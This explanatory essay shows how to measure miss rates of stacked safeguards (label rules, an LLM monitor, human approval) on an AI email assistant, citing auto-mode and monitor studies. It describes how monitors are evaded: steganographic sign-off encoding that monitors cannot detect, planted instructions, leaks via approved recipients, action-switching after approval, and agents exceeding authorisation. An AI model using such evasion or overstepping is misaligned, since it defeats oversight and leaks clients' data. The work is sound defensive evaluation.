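Yang lists gates that check labels or types as untested in this study. Label tracking differs from pattern matching in ways that could make its misses overlap either less or more with a judge's.

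The overlap in misses could be smaller because labels contain information that the text of an action doesn't, so label rules could catch some of the actions that are hardest for judges to catch. As with Tether, a label that moves with the data can stop the upload of a copied client list even when nothing in the upload command looks wrong to a judge.

Label rules may share more of their misses with a judge than Yang's patterns did. Those patterns often missed an action because nobody had written a pattern for it, and such an action can be easy for a judge to recognize as dangerous. Counting escalations as catches, Opus caught 45 of the 46 harmful held-out actions that Yang's rules missed. Label rules don't need a separate pattern for every dangerous command. If they work, they miss only attempts with a wrong label or an approved recipient, like the Brandt email, and a judge often can't tell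 much from the text of these either. The cloud pack had a similar effect on a small scale, because it removed misses that were easy for the judges to catch and left the rest.

This second argument seems stronger for the attempts that get past label rules. It is consistent with *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which argues that in software testing, deterministic checks can restore independence between stages that use similar AI models, but only for the kinds of fault the checks cover. Label rules don't cover cases like the Brandt email.

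The overlap could be larger still if a language model decides the exceptions to the rules. Shim and colleagues prove that their system releases protected data to an unauthorised outsider only if its model-based checker wrongly classifies the output as safe. Within the limits of that proof, every leak that gets past the system is a language model's error. Adding an LLM judge then gives the operator something close to two judges, and Yang found overlap between judges in every case. The checker compares the output with the full text of the protected records, while an ordinary judge may see only the output, and this difference might reduce the overlap.

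The accounting firm's estimated joint miss rate depends heavily on which pair in Yang's data it uses for comparison. The table assumes the firm knows only that its rules miss 20% of attempts and its monitor misses 9.8%. It shows the joint miss rate if their misses overlap as much as those of various pairs in Yang's data, on the rescaled measure with escalations counted as misses.

| If the rules and the monitor overlap like | Rescaled measure | Joint miss rate |
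| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules and a judge, Yang's collections | 0.86 to 1.10 | 1.7% to 2.5% |
| Pattern rules and a judge, RedCode | 0.43 to 0.49 | 4.5% to 4.9% |
| Two judges, Yang's collections | 0.08 to 0.33 | 5.8% to 8.6% |

The highest rate is about five times the lowest, and none of the rows describes label rules.

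## Measuring a monitor's recall on the traffic the rules let through

The firm can replace these borrowed figures with its own by testing its monitor on the leak attempts that its rules let through. The share of these attempts that the monitor catches is its conditional recall, and one minus that share is the second factor in the chain rule.

Recall on a general benchmark can't replace recall on the attempts the rules let through, because the rules change the mix of attempts. In the earlier example, monitors A and B both catch 90.2% of all 1,000 attempts, but of the 200 that the rules let through, A catches 55% (110) and B catches 99%.

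Published figures can mislead in the same way. Claude Code's auto mode caught 92% of the attacks in Sistla and colleagues' comparison, but Tether blocks all of those attacks by itself. An operator who runs both needs to know auto mode's recall on attacks that break no flow rule, and the 92% figure is almost no help in estimating it.

### The same problem in medicine

Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and they have known since 1978 that it depends on which patients take the test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity is 97% in a study that compares hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% in the general population. Tests mostly make mistakes on people near the line between ill and healthy, and a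 hospital has fewer of those people.

Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*. They estimate that a cheap swab test would detect 33% of tuberculosis cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. The same swab detects a larger share of cases in the groups with symptoms because people with worse symptoms tend to carry more bacteria.

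Data-flow rules usually make a monitor look worse, because they remove the obvious cases and leave emails like the one to Brandt. Selection has the opposite effect on a diagnostic test in a clinic, where the patients are easier to diagnose than the general population.

Correlation between tests also has different effects in the two settings. In the surveys that Kendall and colleagues cite, 42% of people with tuberculosis had symptoms and 41% tested positive on a sputum smear. If the two signs were independent, 17% would have had both, but 22% did. The extra overlap helps a programme that requires both signs for a diagnosis but hurts one that accepts either, which would find 61% of cases instead of the 66% expected under independence. Safeguards work like the second programme, since any one of them can stop an email. Kendall and colleagues recommend evaluating tests together on the same people,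 and the same advice applies to safeguards.

### A test procedure

The firm could measure conditional recall as follows:

1. Collect a set of labelled leak attempts. Each one is a complete request to send an email, together with the files the assistant has read and their data-flow labels.
2. Run every attempt through the rules that the firm actually uses, and set aside those that the rules refuse.
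3. Give the monitor the remaining attempts, with the same input it would get in live use, and record its verdicts.
4. Calculate recall separately for each class of leak, such as approved channels and unlabelled data.
5. Weight each class by the share of passed attempts that the firm expects it to make up.

In step 1, the files need the labels they have in the firm's real system, including any mistakes. If the testers correct the labels first, the rules will block attempts that they would let through in practice.

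Step 5 matters because testers rarely write attempts in realistic proportions. Suppose the rules let through 100 attempts that use approved channels and 100 that use unlabelled data. Monitor A catches 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, so its overall recall is 50%. If the firm expects three attempts through approved channels for every one with unlabelled data, the weighted recall is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. If attackers discover the unlabelled folder and reverse the proportions, it drops to 45%. The rules' miss rate has to be calculated for the same assumed mix, or multiplying it by the monitor's miss rate won't give the leak risk for any real situation.

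Testers should submit the attack attempts directly to the safeguards instead of waiting for the agent to make them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that ignores a planted instruction never proposes the harmful call, so a normal attack test doesn't show whether the safeguard would have allowed it. Their tool builds labelled calls from a benchmark's tasks and presents them to the safeguard at each point where the agent could act. In one task, where the agent has to raise a rent payment, the tool also tests whether the safeguard would allow a call that redirects a different payment to an attacker.

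Sharma and colleagues ran this on five safeguards, including auto mode, and found that results changed when they repeated the same questions. The firm should therefore run each attempt several times. The study's main score counts every permission a task doesn't need and weights each by the possible harm, so it isn't a miss rate and can't be used in the chain rule.

A monitor can also get high recall on passed traffic by blocking most of it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by pairing each dangerous task with a safe twin. The twin has the same request and the same command, but the program that the command runs is harmless. Approvers that read only the text of the command tended to block both tasks or neither. For the firm, a twin of the Brandt email might be the same email with a partner's note that the partner had agreed to share. A monitor that blocks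 both emails is blocking partners' notes whether or not the partner agreed to share them.

### Collecting verdicts from live traffic

A written test set contains only the leaks its writers thought of. The firm can supplement it with three kinds of evidence from live traffic.

The firm can run the rules and the monitor in parallel, so that each judges every proposed email, including those the other would block. In a test environment with a fake send-email tool, the firm doesn't need to block anything. On live traffic, it would keep enforcing the rules but still send the refused emails to the monitor and log its verdicts. The log then shows which attempts each layer misses and gives the monitor's miss rate on forbidden flows, which is needed to calculate the product bound.

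A test without blocking leaves out the attempts an agent makes after it is blocked. When a safeguard refuses an action, the agent often tries another route, and auto mode explicitly instructs it to look for a safer one. These later attempts may be harder to catch than the first, so the firm should collect some from live use and add them to its test set.

The firm can also insert test leaks with invented client data into the stream of proposed emails. The program discards each one after the last safeguard has decided. The firm knows how many leaks it inserted, so it can calculate recall directly.

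Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had shared some of the attacks so that Anthropic could fix the weaknesses, so the 7% is probably slightly too low. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. The miss rate on seeded leaks can always differ from the real one, because someone has to decide what the seeded leaks look like.

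The third option is to audit a random sample of the emails that the monitor allowed. It is the only one of the three that can find real leaks nobody had imagined, but it is also the easiest to get wrong.

### Verification bias

Operators tend to investigate only the actions that a monitor flags. This measures precision, the share of flagged actions that are real problems, but it can't show what the monitor missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from labour economics, where a language model labels job advertisements as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the advertisements labelled "remote" would find that the label was nearly always right, but might never notice how many remote jobs the model had missed.

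When a study checks flagged cases more often than unflagged ones, the recall it calculates is too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs in their studies because patients with a normal test result seldom have the biopsy that would show whether the result was wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 analysis of real auto mode sessions has the same limitation. It covered only sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged, so it can't give auto mode's miss rate.

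Begg and Greenes devised a simple correction. It assumes that the unchecked cases with a given test result contain the disease as often as the checked ones do:

estimated misses = allowed emails × (leaks found in the audit ÷ emails audited)

corrected recall = leaks caught ÷ (leaks caught + estimated misses)

Suppose the rules let 49,000 emails through in a year when attackers target the assistant. The monitor flags 1,000 and allows 48,000. Staff check all the flagged emails and find 55 leak attempts. They also check 4,800 of the allowed emails, chosen at random, and find 5 leaks.

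The staff found five missed leak attempts in a tenth of the allowed emails, so the monitor probably missed about 50 in total. It caught 55, so its estimated recall is 55/105, or 52%. Counting only the five misses they found would give 55/60, or 92%, and checking only flagged emails would give 100%. If the staff had checked only some of the flagged emails, they would have to scale up the 55 in the same way.

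A low leak rate among allowed emails can hide this. In the example, only about 0.1% of the allowed emails are leaks, which sounds excellent. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the identity that connects the two figures:

leak rate among allowed emails = leak rate among all emails × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share flagged)

Here "all emails" means those that pass the rules. About 0.21% of them are leak attempts, so the leak rate would be only 0.21% even if the monitor flagged nothing. The 0.1% rate is low mostly because leak attempts are rare, not because the monitor catches them.

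### How fragile the correction is

The corrected recall depends on five leaks found in the audit. If the audit had found four, recall would be 58%, and if it had found six, 48%. Chance could change the count by more than one. Even after the staff have read 4,800 emails, a 95% interval for the number of missed leaks runs from about 16 to 117, which puts recall between 32% and 77%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how this affects medical research. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 women, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. The study found no false negatives, but Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single one would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

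The firm would have that problem in a quiet year. If the passed traffic contained only about ten leak attempts, monitor A would miss four or five, and a one-in-ten audit would more likely than not find none of those it missed. The formula would then give a recall of 100%.

The audit becomes more useful if the firm samples the emails most likely to be leaks at a higher rate. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that sorts content for quality review, audits the items it passes with known but unequal probabilities, then weights each audited item by one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose 8,000 of the firm's 48,000 allowed emails quote a client file. Staff could audit half of those and one in 50 of the other 40,000, which is still 4,800 emails. Each leak found in the first group then counts as two, and each leak found in the second counts as 50. If staff find 23 leaks in the first group and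 none in the second, the estimate is 46 misses and a recall of 54%, based on 23 observed leaks instead of five. But one leak in the second group would add 50 misses and lower the estimated recall to 36%. *PinSieve* caps extreme weights for this reason, which introduces some bias.

Whatever the design, staff have to choose at random which emails to audit within each group. If they audit the allowed emails that clients complained about, they will overestimate the number of misses. If the choice of emails to audit depends on several tests, staff can apply the correction separately to each combination of results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests.

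Staff also need to check allowed emails as carefully as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard based on follow-up. The firm would make a similar compromise if a partner checked each flagged email against the client's file, while an allowed email counted as harmless unless somebody complained, which someone who receives another company's secrets has little reason to do.

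### What an auditor needs besides the message

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an email whether it leaks anything. Suppose the assistant ends half its emails with "Kind regards" and half with "Best wishes". If it chooses at random, the ending reveals nothing. If it uses "Best wishes" only for clients in financial trouble, and half the clients are in trouble, the emails look the same as before, but anyone who knows the code learns which clients are in trouble.

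*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its auditor knows exactly how often an agent sends each possible message, but not which private data lay behind any particular one. The amount of leaked information can then be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on how varied the data and the messages are. The auditor can determine the amount from the messages alone only if the private data never varies or the agent always sends the same message.

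Another experiment used a small language model that routed incident reports to the right team. For each report, the model drafted 16 messages and the program sent the first one that encoded a private bit. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and the messages still routed 98.6% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.9% without the encoding. General-purpose monitors did no better than guessing. A monitor with knowledge of this method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 when it combined 16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more careful version of the method reduced that monitor's score to 0.540 and still leaked the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

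The firm therefore needs a trustworthy record of which files the assistant had read before each email. With that record, an auditor can check whether the sign-off varies with the client's finances. Seeded leaks come with such a record, because the firm invented the data. The more ordinary Brandt email repeats the partner's note openly, but an auditor still has to open Brandt's file to find out that the note was private.

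### How many attempts a test needs

The rules refuse 800 of the 1,000 attempts in the example, so only 200 count towards conditional recall. The monitor catches 110 of them, and the exact 95% interval runs from 47.8% to 62.0%. A monitor with recall at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of catching 110 or more, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of catching 110 or fewer. The interval for recall on all 1,000 attempts is much narrower, from 88.2% to 92.0%, but that recall includes attempts the rules refuse anyway. If we ignore the uncertainty in the rules' 20% miss rate, the interval for the joint miss rate runs from 7.6% to 10.4%.

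Estimates for a single class are even less precise. Monitor A catches 20 of the 50 attempts with unlabelled data, so the interval for its recall on that class is 26% to 55%.

Samples shrink in the same way in real tests. Yang's test included 560 harmful actions, but the rules let only 75 of them through, and Opus missed 7 of those 75. The exact confidence interval for Opus's miss rate on harmful actions the rules let through is 4% to 18%, so its true recall on them could be as low as 82%.

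The firm would need about 380 passed attempts to estimate a recall near 55% to within 5 percentage points, and about 1,060 to get within 3 points. If the rules let through one attempt in five, the testers would have to write about 1,900 or 5,300 attempts, respectively. They can write fewer if they write mostly the kinds of attempts that the rules are likely to let through, but they still have to run these attempts through the rules in case they guessed wrong.

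A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If it misses a share m of attempts, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when m is about 3/n. A perfect score on the 200 attempts the rules let through is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%. A vendor who used all 1,000 attempts as n would wrongly claim a limit of 0.3%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the monitor would have to catch all of 3,000 attempts that the rules let through.

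All of this assumes the attempts are independent, but testers often write one scenario and vary the names. If each scenario has k variants, and the monitor's results on variants of the same scenario have correlation r, n attempts provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

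The test attempts must also be new to the monitor. If the firm adjusts the monitor's prompt until the monitor does well on the 200, the score no longer reliably predicts how well it will do on other attempts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with relevant items that a first filter misses, uses one set of labels to choose the filter and a separate set to compute the final bound.

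### Auto mode's published miss rates

Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement from March 2026, says that a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a more complicated picture, with three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run without review, as do actions that the user's own settings allow.
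- File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags.

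The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage raises the miss rate, because the classifier blocks a call only if both stages flag it. The miss rate rose from 6.6% with one stage to 17% with both on a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

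Anthropic's 17% miss rate for the classifier comes from only 52 actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the exact 95% confidence interval is 8% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

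In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts for four clean-up and maintenance jobs, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. The user's aim was clear, but the prompts varied in how vaguely they named the targets, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. Items the agent was allowed to change sat beside similar ones it wasn't allowed to touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of the 142, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The interval accounts for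 the fact that actions from the same prompt may be related, but not for errors by the model that graded them.

These 115 misses have two different causes, as the table shows.

| Outcome for an unauthorised action | Actions | Share of the 142 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier judged it and blocked it | 27 | 19.0% |
| The classifier judged it and allowed it | 64 | 45.1% |
| It never reached the classifier | 51 | 35.9% |

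The 51 unauthorised actions that the classifier didn't judge were all file edits inside the project folder. For instance, when an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it removed them from the project's inventory file instead. The classifier missed 70.3% of the 91 unauthorised actions it did judge.

The two causes need different fixes. A perfect classifier would still miss the 35.9% it never receives. Sending it the file edits as well would lower the total miss rate only to about 70%, if it classified them no more accurately than the other actions. The accounting firm would create a similar gap if it exempted routine acknowledgements from its monitor to save money. The firm's test should therefore record whether the monitor gave a verdict.

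The size of this gap in Ji and colleagues' test is partly due to their setup, which kept the records the agent was supposed to manage in project files. They didn't test data leaks, where the gap may matter less because editing a local file doesn't send it anywhere. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists file operations in the working folder as allowed by default. But when the agent commits or pushes a change, newer versions of the classifier also check whether the change would send secrets outside once it runs.

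Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are very different. The false-alarm rate also differed: the classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it judged in their test, compared with 0.4% of calls in Anthropic's traffic. Within the test, the miss rate was 94.4% for prompts that named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest ones, though part of that difference comes from the mix of jobs.

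| Workload | Dangerous actions | Auto mode's miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, judged actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% |

All four rates date from March and April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a comparison with human testers, but that comparison used yet another workload.

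Many of the synthetic attempts to send data out target places that label rules would refuse anyway. The attempts that pass the accounting firm's rules have a permitted recipient, and whether they are leaks depends on whether anyone agreed to share this particular information. They are therefore closer to what Ji and colleagues tested than to the synthetic attempts. Until the firm has its own results, it would be reckless to assume a miss rate of 5.7% on passed traffic and cautious to assume 70%.

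## What human approval adds after the rules and the monitor

Since the monitor may miss most of the leaks that get past the rules, the firm might hope that a person will catch the rest. How much a person adds depends first on what they see. Some operators have a person approve every sensitive action, such as every email to an outside address. Others show the person only what the monitor escalates. The same formula covers both arrangements:

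share of leak attempts the person stops = P(the attempt reaches the person) × P(the person refuses it, given that it reached them)

In the first example, the monitor escalated 20 of the 1,000 leak attempts and allowed 10. If the person sees only escalations, the first factor is 2%. The person refused 75% of those 20, which cut the leak rate from 3% to 1.5%. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't get it below 1%, because the reviewer never sees the 10 emails that the monitor allows.

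If the person has to approve every email that the rules and the monitor don't block, all 30 attempts reach the person and the first factor rises to 3%. But they also have to read almost 50,000 harmless emails a year, which may lower the second factor a lot.

### An experiment with both arrangements

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested both arrangements on people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only the ten that a language model had escalated, including all seven unwanted ones.

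Every unwanted action therefore reached a person in both groups. The people who saw everything refused 142 of 238 (60%), and those who saw only escalations refused 166 of 308 (54%). The gap could easily be due to chance with groups this small, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

The refusal rate varied much more between actions. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Of the seven actions, that post was the closest to a data leak.

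A third group wrote their own rules in advance. For each kind of action they could choose "allow", "never" or "ask", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, a higher share than either of the other groups. We can't tell why from Yan's data.

Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and a real assistant would propose far fewer unwanted actions than the simulation's seven in 18. The firm therefore shouldn't expect its staff to refuse 60% of leaks.

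### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a larger study before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

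Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to judge. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so approval fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

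In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss a harmful one. Anthropic suspects that people approve out of habit, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is weak evidence of habit, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

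Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead in these comparisons. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. Most importantly for the accounting firm, the tests involved dangerous commands rather than data leaks. The text of a command often shows that it is dangerous, but the Brandt email looks like ordinary correspondence, so it should be harder to catch. But a partner who knows the firm may drop Brandt has background knowledge the testers lacked. The 13.6% could be too high or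 too low for the firm.

### Approvals that nobody reads

The first factor can be well below 100% even if the operator wants a person to approve everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent works, but users often turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

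Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, which range from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, so the first factor was zero. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

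These counts can't be turned into a refusal rate, because people rarely write a public report about a bad command they refused.

Users who leave the prompts on read some more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from past approvals may therefore turn approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule.

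### Why a person misses what the earlier layers missed

The emails that get past the rules and the monitor tend to look normal, because the rules have blocked those addressed to the wrong recipients and the monitor has blocked many of those with suspicious text. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, and only the file's history reveals the leak.

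Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how far the testers' misses overlapped with auto mode's:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and chance would produce a count as low as 6 less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were different.

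Multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 9.5%, but the actual rate is 10.4%. The error looks small because the testers missed so much that the joint rate couldn't be much higher than the product. The correlation between the misses (phi) is only 0.09, but it can't exceed 0.14 when the miss rates are this far apart.

The testers never saw auto mode's verdicts, so the verdicts can't have influenced them. The commands that auto mode missed probably also looked less alarming to people.

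In a live system, the lack of a warning from the monitor can add to the overlap, because an employee who knows that the monitor has checked an email may take it as a sign that the email is safe. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper about nuclear plant operators, traces linked human errors to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists until new information changes it. Without an escalation to provide new information, the reviewer sees their existing assumption confirmed.

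The earlier layers also make leaks rarer among the emails the person sees, and people tend to miss threats more often when they are rare. In the earlier audit example, one in every 18 of the 1,000 flagged emails is a leak attempt, compared with one in every 960 of the 48,000 allowed emails. Someone who reads the allowed emails may get used to approving them long before reaching a leak attempt.

### THERP's dependence formulas

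Nuclear engineers have put numbers on this kind of dependence for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It starts with k, the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing earlier affects them, and raises it if an earlier task has failed. THERP has five levels of dependence, and all five formulas have the same form:

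P(person misses, given that the earlier layer missed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies the formulas to the testers' miss rate of 0.864 and to a much better reviewer's miss rate of 0.05.

| Dependence | a | Formula | k = 0.864 | k = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.864 | 0.050 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.871 | 0.098 |
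| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 0.932 | 0.525 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dependence multiplies the share that the person catches by 1 − a. High dependence halves the testers' catch rate from 13.6% to 6.8%, but their miss rate rises only from 86.4% to 93.2%. The better reviewer's miss rate becomes ten times as high. A firm with excellent reviewers therefore has more reason to worry about dependence than one whose reviewers approve everything without checking.

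The values of a have little behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once there were data. They show how to estimate a from counts:

a = (m − wk) ÷ (w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of cases in which the earlier layer failed, and m is the number in which both layers failed. Anthropic's counts give w = 116 and m = 110, so a is about 0.62, between high and complete dependence. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.20 to 0.86, because the estimate depends on only six refusals. Yang and Park's estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from 0.20 to 1 across eight pairs of actions, each with only one or two joint failures.

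THERP was designed for small human tasks, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, so applying it to a monitor followed by a person is a stretch. Whaley and Kelly warn against applying its dependence levels uncritically even to larger human tasks. They discuss a rule that assumes at least moderate dependence for the third error in a row when people check each other's work. A person who comes after the data-flow rules and the monitor would be third, which would put the testers' miss rate at 0.883 or higher. But the rule is meant for someone who checks a colleague's work and may trust that colleague too much. The firm could use the five levels to see how sensitive its estimate is to dependence, but it can't tell from them which level applies.

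Whaley and Kelly also describe how dependence can end. In their example, operators of a shut-down reactor overlook a falling coolant level. The pumps then start to malfunction and set off alarms, which force the operators to think again, so the first mistake doesn't make a second one more likely. An approval screen might also make a reviewer think again if it shows something that the rules and the monitor didn't use.

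### What better approval screens achieve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each person used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

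| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the third, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each screen.

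These miss rates probably understate those in real use, where far fewer than half of all requests are malicious. The researchers also supplied correct statements for the fourth screen, while a live system would have to work them out. In a separate test, the software for this detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the software gets a file's history wrong, the screen could make a leak look safe to the reviewer. If the firm's rules and approval screen relied on the same faulty records, they would have a new common cause of failure.

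*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that the agent often writes the description the person approves. In the paper's system, a separate program writes the approval card from the actual tool call and then carries out only that call. In scripted tests, switching the action after approval always worked when the approval covered a whole session and never worked when it covered one exact action.

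The researchers tested the cards on simulated approvers and language models, so the results aren't evidence about people. One simulated approver compared each card perfectly with the user's task. Attacks got past it 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description, and 3% of the time (interval 0% to 11%) with the trusted card. Another approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included it, so the trusted card didn't help at all until the researchers removed the explanation. Removing it cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 5%.

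Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

A trusted card would reveal a hidden recipient in one of the assistant's emails. It wouldn't be enough for the Brandt email, because the reviewer needs to see that the sentence about the stock figures came from an internal note.

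### What the person should see

The table covers the 30 leak attempts in 1,000 that the rules and the monitor don't block. The 75% refusal rate is the one assumed earlier. The other rates come from the studies by Yan and Anthropic, neither of which measured how often people refuse to approve leaks by email.

| What the person sees | Share refused | Attempts stopped | Leak rate of the stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
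| 20 escalated emails | 75% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 20 escalated emails | 54% | 11 | 1.9% |
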